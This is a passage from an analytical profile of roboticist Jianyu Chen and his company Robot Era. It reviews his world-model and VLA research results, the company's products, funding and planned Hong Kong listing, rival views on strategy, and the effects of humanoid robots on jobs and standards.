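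On Metaworld, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, one policy succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 57.4% for the best competing method, GR-1. The policy scored 59.2% without the extra video training and 43.6% without image prediction, so prediction seems to help even when there is no additional video. With a real arm, the policy succeeded on 72% of familiar tasks, against 69% for a re-implemented RT-2, and its lead was larger on unfamiliar objects.

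Chen has also claimed the first world-action model. If the term means a model that predicts future observations and actions together, GR-1 came earlier, in a paper posted in December 2023. *Prediction with Action* went online in November 2024 and describes GR-1 as predicting images and actions in sequence. It may still have been the first to generate both in a single diffusion process. *Unified World Models* (2025), which also couples video and action diffusion, cites it as a predecessor.

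In the 2025 interview, Chen also mistakenly said that this paper and its successor, Video Prediction Policy, both appeared at the ICML conference. According to his homepage and the papers themselves, the earlier one appeared at NeurIPS 2024 and the later one at ICML 2025.

The joint method was slow because it had to generate finished images before each movement. In *Video Prediction Policy*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that a robot doesn't need such images. They tuned a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters on about 370,000 recordings of people and robots handling objects. At each decision, the generator makes a single pass, which produces a blurry outline of the next moments. A second network compresses the generator's internal features, and a diffusion policy turns them into movements. In effect, the policy learns to follow the robot's arm through the predicted scene. The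 system makes 7 to 10 predictions a second.

On CALVIN, a simulated test with five instructions in a row, the policy completed 4.33 on average in a setting it had not trained in, against 3.65 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The real-robot tests used an ordinary arm and a 12-jointed hand. The best rival there was SuSIE, which generates a picture of the goal and then steers towards it:

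| Real-robot test | SuSIE | Video Prediction Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, familiar tasks | 56% | 85% |
| Arm, unseen tasks | 46% | 73% |
| Hand, familiar tasks | 45% | 75% |
| Hand, unseen tasks | 28% | 60% |
| Hand, tool use | 23% | 68% |

"Unseen" means a new object or background, such as a tennis ball absent from the robot data, not a new kind of action. None of the competing methods tested on real robots was a VLA built on a large vision-language model, so the table doesn't show which of Chen's last two stages works better. The newer method scored 68.2% on Metaworld, below the 72.5% of *Prediction with Action*. The competing methods have identical scores in the two papers, which suggests that the test was the same.

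### Practising inside a learned model

Chen's next two world-model papers came from a collaboration with Chelsea Finn's robot-learning group at Stanford. Yanjiang Guo, a first author of both *DoReMi* and *Prediction with Action*, lists Stanford as well as Tsinghua on these papers and is probably the link between the two groups. In these papers, the world model serves as a simulator in which an existing VLA can train, rather than controlling the robot itself.

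In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on 95,599 recordings of a robot arm, about a fifth of which show failed attempts. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs a second of movement, the video model generates what three cameras would show, and the VLA responds to those images. A memory of earlier frames keeps the scene consistent for more than 20 seconds.

They first used the world model to test three published VLAs, which followed instructions about as well in the generated world as in the real one but completed the task less often. The model simulated collisions, sliding and rotation badly, and it sometimes left out a robot's second try after a failed grasp.

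They then used the model to improve π0.5, a strong VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. For each task they generated 400 attempts, varying the wording of the instruction or the arm's starting position. People picked out 25 to 50 successes, and they trained the VLA on those. Its success rate on unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. This large gain required no new real-world data, but it was in interpreting the task. Guo and colleagues did not expect the model to be accurate enough to improve the VLA's physical skill on familiar instructions.

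That was the aim of Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*. They chose five kinds of task with much contact or soft material, such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. Each round has four steps:

1. The VLA makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task.
2. The world model trains on those attempts, including the failures.
3. The VLA makes 500 attempts at each inside the improved model, and a vision-language model judges which succeed.
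4. The VLA trains on the real and generated successes.

Two rounds raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Training on real successes alone accounted for most of the gain, and the generated attempts added 11.6 points.

The failures mattered most for the world model. In 20 real clips where the robot failed, a model tuned only on expert demonstrations showed it succeeding in 11. After training on the VLA's own attempts, the model made this mistake in only one clip, but it missed 4 of 30 real successes instead of 2.

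### The case for world models

Chen argues that prediction should be the base of a robot's intelligence, because language leaves out physical detail that video contains and policies that imitate demonstrations generalise poorly to new tasks.

Chen told KrASIA that language was "too dominant" in VLAs, which start as language models and learn to see and act later, and he noted that monkeys manage dexterous tasks without speaking. An instruction such as "pour the water" does leave out the angle of the jug and the speed of the wrist, but a VLA also trains on images and recorded movements, which can supply the missing detail. Chen's own results suggest that pretraining on language and images is valuable. In HiRT's simulated kitchen with unfamiliar colours, the policy guided by a vision-language model succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 33% for RT-1, an earlier Google model that gets only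 an encoding of the instruction.

Chen said in June 2026 that video is "more closely aligned" with how robots perceive the world, as 闫 (2026) reports in *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*. The ablations in *Video Prediction Policy* support him. Removing both the video generator's original training and the internet recordings lowered the CALVIN score from 4.33 to 1.63. Yet the Stanford results show that a model can learn from a great deal of video and still get collisions wrong or predict success where an attempt fails. Video also doesn't record force directly. More video may help, but suitable data is scarce. In *China’s robot firms’ lament*, Wency Chen (2026) quotes Yao Maoqing of the humanoid maker AgiBot, who considers the available data on the physical world far from adequate and a bottleneck for world models. Jianyu Chen also considers scarce data a major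 challenge and wants deployed robots to collect more.

The 38.7% that π0.5 scored on unfamiliar instructions and objects supports his view of imitation, but it doesn't favour world-action models over VLAs. *Prediction with Action* and *Video Prediction Policy* also learn their movements from demonstrations, and they generalised to new objects and backgrounds, which are a smaller change than a new task. π0.5, which is a VLA, more than doubled its score after training on generated successes, so its weakness was not a fixed limit of its design.

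The conclusion therefore goes further than the evidence, which clearly shows that predicting the future helps a robot learn, but not that prediction is the right base or that the robot must predict while it acts. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses future prediction to train a policy, then discards the part that predicts. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) adds prediction to a pretrained language model, so it belongs to both of Chen's last two stages. Other recent systems are closer to his position. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) gets its actions from a single pass of a video model, much as *Video Prediction Policy* does, while *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) predicts compact visual features instead of video frames. Chen's own group still uses language too, and its 2026 model BagelVLA combines planning in words with visual prediction and action.

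### Practice after imitation

Chen's case for reinforcement learning is separate and better supported. He told KrASIA in 2025 that most VLAs learn only by watching others. He compared this to learning table tennis from videos and a few moves with a coach, after which "you might still suck". He argued that a robot has to practise and adjust, especially in physical tasks. In 2019, he had made a similar argument about driving.

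VLAW supports his view, though its method is only a rough form of reinforcement learning. In the full version, each action in the training data gets a weight of exp(A/β), where A measures how much better than usual the action turned out and β sets how strongly that counts. Guo and colleagues instead give every action in a successful attempt a weight of 1 and every action in a failed one a weight of 0, so the VLA learns to imitate its own successes. This is stable and simple, but a clumsy movement in a successful attempt counts as much as a good one.

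Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, also learns from the robot's own practice. Its training gives the policy an extra input that indicates how good each action was, instead of weighting the actions. Practice still takes a lot of human work, because people have to reset the scene and watch the robot. VLAW's two rounds took 500 real attempts for five kinds of task. Its tests don't show whether practice at one kind of task improves performance on others.

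## Robot Era and Chen's public views on robots, work and risk

Chen founded Robot Era in August 2023, a month after *DoReMi* went online. According to 刘, IIIS and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute incubated the company. Tsinghua University is a shareholder. 信報財經新聞's *IPO丨機械人初創星動紀元擬港上市傳籌78億* (2026) cites the company's website for the claim that Tsinghua holds shares in no other embodied AI company.

Chen still has his university post, and his research overlaps with the business. For example, in an article on a funding round in July 2026, 刘 describes *VLAW* as joint work by Robot Era and Chelsea Finn's group at Stanford.

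### Products

By then the company had launched three robots. The L7 walks on two legs and stands 1.71 metres tall. It can run at 4 metres per second and carry 20 kilograms with both arms. The Q5 moves on wheels, carries 10 kilograms per arm and can reach from the floor to above 2 metres. Robot Era offers it for education, healthcare, commerce and entertainment. The M7 is only an upper body, for jobs such as sorting and scanning parcels. The Wire China reports that one of the company's humanoids ran through the Gobi Desert in sneakers.

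Robot Era sells its robotic hands separately. The XHAND 1 is about the size of a human hand and has 12 powered joints. An outside force can push the joints back, which makes the hand useful for research on imitation and reinforcement learning.

The company's main AI model is ERA-42, which 刘 describes as an end-to-end VLA that combines vision, understanding, prediction and action. It therefore fits between the last two stages in Chen's account of the field. Neither 刘 nor KrASIA gives test results for ERA-42, so the scores in Chen's papers are not evidence of how well the commercial model works.

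Robot Era says it develops more than 95% of its hardware itself, including motors, drivers and reducers (gearboxes that trade speed for force), according to 凤凰网科技's *星动纪元被曝筹备香港上市，今年融资已近50亿元* (2026). The article doesn't explain what the percentage counts. If it counts part designs, a few expensive bought-in components could still matter a lot. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoid makers in general still depend on Nvidia's chips and software.

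### Funding and the planned listing

KrASIA, 刘 and DoNews' *星动纪元*, a running list of news about the company, together cover six funding rounds:

| Announced | Amount | Investors include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Nearly 300 million yuan | Alibaba (co-lead), Lenovo | DoNews |
| July 2025 | Nearly 500 million yuan | CDH VGC and Haier Capital (co-leads) | KrASIA |
| November 2025 | Nearly 1 billion yuan | Geely Capital (lead), BAIC | DoNews |
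| March 2026 | 1 billion yuan | Samsung | DoNews |
| April 2026 | Over $200 million | SF Group (lead), Sequoia China | 刘 |
| July 2026 | 1 billion yuan | A fund of the state-owned investor Chengtong (lead) | 刘 |

The March round valued the company at more than 10 billion yuan.

Both 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo's *RobotEra Reportedly Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) put the total raised in 2026 at nearly 5 billion yuan, but the three rounds they list add up to about 3.35 billion, using 刘's conversion of the April round to about 1.35 billion yuan. An undisclosed investment could account for the difference. The total may also cover a longer period, since the five rounds from July 2025 onwards come to about 4.85 billion.

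On 17 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Robot Era was considering a Hong Kong listing to raise $800 million to $1 billion, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. At 刘's exchange rate, that is 5.4 to 6.75 billion yuan, more than all six rounds in the table. Gasgoo adds that the company had hired advisers, the details were still under discussion, and Robot Era had not commented.

Humanoid.guide's *Robotera Weighs Hong Kong IPO as Humanoid Listings Build* noted that the company had filed no prospectus. Robot Era could still have applied confidentially, which Hong Kong allows. Its rival X Square Robot reportedly did so that same month, according to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026). A prospectus would add audited accounts to the public figures on Robot Era's business, most of which come from the company.

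### Orders, deliveries and warehouses

By June 2025, Robot Era had delivered more than 200 units and had hundreds more in production, according to KrASIA. In April 2026, DoNews reported deliveries on the order of a thousand robots. In August, The Standard reported just over 200 "so far this year", which is probably the 2025 number repeated.

DoNews reports that Robot Era's total orders had reached 500 million yuan by March 2026 and that about half its business was overseas. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so that sum would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,700 of them. This is compatible with the deliveries, though the orders may include hands and other parts. For comparison, MERICS estimates that all Chinese companies produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025.

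Chen has also said that nine of the world's ten most valuable technology companies are Robot Era customers. KrASIA names Haier Smart Home and Lenovo as examples of clients, but neither is close to the top ten. Chen's claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how much these companies rely on the robots, because a company counts as a customer even if its research lab has bought only one robotic hand. Chen did say that some clients buy dozens of units at a time and already use them.

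Logistics is Robot Era's main market for working robots. The company signed a joint development agreement with SF's technology arm in January 2026, three months before SF led its funding round. By August, its systems were in regular operation at more than ten logistics centres in China, with SF and China Post as partners, according to earlier company disclosures cited by 凤凰网科技.

This would be a real advance on the small, single-site trials that MERICS describes as typical of humanoids in China. But neither 凤凰网科技 nor Gasgoo reports how many robots work at each centre, how fast they sort, or how often a person has to help. SF is also an investor, so its use of the robots is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by an unconnected company would be.

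### Why build both brain and body?

Chen told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an interview that KrASIA translated, that a robot without a brain is "just scrap metal" and that a brain without a body isn't a robot. A finished robot does need both, but that doesn't mean one company has to make both. Physical Intelligence, for example, whose π0.5 model Chen's group used in its Stanford research, relies on partners for hardware.

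His practical arguments are better. A company that makes only the brain has to train it on other companies' robots, and each new type needs its own system for collecting data. It also has nothing to sell until the brain is good enough. Robot Era sells whatever is ready, which Chen calls "laying eggs along the way". The sales bring in money, and also data when customers put the robots to work. He said in 2025 that the hands were already profitable.

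The hardware is modular, so the same joints and motors can go into different machines. A robot that has to climb stairs gets legs, one that works on a flat floor gets wheels, and one that replaces a single factory workstation may need only a torso. Chen starts from the human form because a model can then learn from the huge number of videos of people, and because he expects simpler robots to be easy to derive from it.

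He applies the same logic to software. He wants one general model, adjusted for each task, because he thinks a thousand separate models would never learn from one another. Chen says his general model already beats small specialised ones after this adjustment and learns new tasks faster.

The plan depends on data, and Chen estimated in 2025 that collecting as much robot data as the text used to train ChatGPT would take thousands of years. Robot Era therefore trains its models first on video and then on a smaller amount of high-quality data from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In June 2026, Chen told Liu Caiyi of China.org.cn and other reporters that robots in warehouses and factories also produce data that improves the models, and that better models lead to more deployments.

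The gains from real attempts in *VLAW* give some support to this idea, but *VLAW* covered five kinds of task, and a warehouse may offer much less variety. Chen says that diversity is the key to useful data and that logistics is mostly moving boxes. A thousand robots sorting parcels could produce a lot of data that is of very little use for training a robot to handle a screwdriver. Chen sees manufacturing as the next market, and because it requires finer movements and tools, it would make the data more varied.

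### The case against

Wang Qian, the chief executive of X Square Robot, disagrees with much of this strategy. In *A PR stunt*, a KrASIA interview from around May 2025, he used that phrase to describe humanoids doing repetitive factory work. He argued that older machines often do such jobs better because factories demand speed and accuracy. He also thinks factories are too orderly for training a general model, which needs randomness and open-ended interaction.

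The economics mostly support Wang's first point. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". It also cites an estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's cost at 80,000 yuan a year. That estimate assumes that the robot fully replaces the worker. At half the efficiency, it saves 40,000 yuan a year on one shift, so a 300,000-yuan robot would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, not counting repairs and electricity. If the robot lasted long enough, running it for three shifts a day would cut this to two and a half years.

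These are averages for the industry, and Robot Era's robots may do better. Parcels also vary more in shape and position than parts on an assembly line, which gives a flexible robot more of an advantage. The robots need to be compared with conventional sorting machines as well as with people, but the sources above include no such comparison from Robot Era.

Wang also accepts selling by-products "along the way" but thinks a company that spends too long on them loses sight of its goal. X Square put about two-thirds of its budget into developing models and related work. Wang and Chen are competitors, so each has an interest in his own argument. They do agree in part. X Square also makes hardware, and Wang said that Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, performs far worse on new hardware, which supports Chen's case for developing a robot's brain and body together.

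The answer may depend on how much computing power the brain needs. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chip designer Moore Threads, said that AI models for robots were "at least five years behind" language models. According to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026), he said that most VLAs have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while earlier language models had reached 100 billion. Many teams train VLAs on a few dozen graphics processors, but Zhang expects the next big advances in world models to require thousands or tens of thousands.

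Moore Threads sells those processors, so Zhang has a commercial interest in this forecast. Size is also a poor measure of progress in robotics, where a model has to respond quickly and data is scarce. But if Zhang is right, Robot Era will have to pay for a very large computing cluster while also designing motors, building robots and supporting customers. Sales of robot hands would cover only a small part of those costs, which may be one reason for the planned listing. Chen said in 2025 that the company would eventually need much more AI and manufacturing capacity.

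Others at the conference doubted that robots need so much data. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich is teaching robots to work out the purpose of what they see people do, so they don't have to learn every sequence of movements separately. If this works, having a large fleet of robots to collect data would be less of an advantage.

### Robots at home

In the 2025 interview, Chen expected early household robots to reach wealthy homes within three to five years (2028 to 2030). He also suggested that families might start to own one or two robots for chores or company within five years. Cheaper, more adaptable machines for the mass market would come later.

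He sounded more cautious in June 2026. According to Liu Caiyi, he said that humanoids still faced significant technical barriers to wide use in homes, and that logistics and industry were the most promising markets for now. He did not withdraw his earlier forecast in these remarks, and it is compatible with them, because a few expensive robots in rich households would not amount to wide use.

Wang also forecast three to five years for household robots, so Chen's forecast was not unusual among founders. In August 2026, experts cited by Yicai Global estimated that large-scale deployment was three to eight years away, depending on the use. Homes are likely to be towards the later end because they are less predictable than warehouses, and a household robot has to work around children and pets without an engineer nearby.

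### What happens to the workers?

Asked in 2025 which factory jobs robots couldn't yet do, Chen said that in theory they could take over any repetitive task on a production line, though this was still hard. He expected "massive social change" if that happened and thought the change would be good. In his view, robots would do the dirty, dangerous and dull jobs that young people no longer want, people would move to more meaningful work, and everything would become cheaper.

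Chen talks about replacement more bluntly than the Chinese government does. According to MERICS, a government policy document from August 2025 encourages people to think of AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution".

His conclusion depends on several assumptions, the first being that people don't want these jobs. Young people may well avoid production lines, but many current workers are older and need the wages. Chen's business strategy also complicates this assumption. In the same interview, he said that Robot Era looks for "high-value" tasks, which he defined as jobs where people earn high wages. Some unwanted jobs, such as dangerous ones, can be well paid, but a company following this rule would choose a pleasant, well-paid job over a miserable, badly paid one if a robot could do both.

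He also assumes that people who lose these jobs will find better ones, but a shortage of robot engineers does not mean that a 50-year-old parcel sorter will become one. MERICS cites several studies projecting that AI will displace jobs in China much faster than it creates them. MERICS singles out the country's nearly 300 million migrant workers, who typically have insecure jobs and no social safety net. Youth unemployment is already around 17%.

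Lower prices would help only people who still have an income. If everything became 20% cheaper, a household that lost half its income could buy only 62.5% of what it bought before. Chen's argument therefore depends on some way of sharing the gains, such as unemployment insurance, retraining or taxes on the companies that benefit. He did not propose one in the published interview, which is an edited transcript. MERICS doubts that the government will fill the gap with a welfare state, though it sees signs of more attention to job losses in the latest five-year plan.

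The best reply on Chen's behalf is that China's workforce is shrinking. If robots arrive slowly, they can replace people who retire, and few workers need to lose their jobs. Humanoids are still few enough for this. China's total for 2025 was 12,800, compared with 556,000 conventional industrial robots. But Chen is trying to build a general-purpose robot that improves as more of them go to work, and the faster he succeeds, the more likely robots are to replace workers before they retire.

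### Safety, standards and governance

Chen does not address AI alignment, catastrophic risk or governance in the 2025 interview or in Liu Caiyi's account of his June 2026 remarks. The closest he comes to discussing safety is saying that a model that learns only from clean, ideal examples "won't handle messy or dangerous situations". This concerns reliability, and it is a sensible reason to collect failures as well as successes.

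Robot Era's products may or may not use Chen's academic work on safety. KrASIA, 刘 and Gasgoo describe the robots' hardware and models without mentioning state constraints, reachability or safety certificates. These methods would be relevant to a machine that can run at 4 metres per second or lift heavy loads near people, but a company can also limit the risk to people with speed caps, fences and emergency stops.

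In November 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a 65-member committee on standards for humanoid robots, including safety. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reported that the committee included Tsinghua scholars but did not name them, so the article doesn't show whether Chen is a member.

The ministry set up the committee on 26 December with 76 members, more than half of them from companies, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two of Robot Era's competitors, among the deputy chairs.

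The committee's first framework, released on 28 February 2026, covers humanoids from components to the end of their working lives, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, told the August conference that companies kept solving the same problems because their sensors, software and data formats differed. Common formats would make it easier to train one brain for many companies' robots, which would weaken one of Chen's main reasons for building his own.
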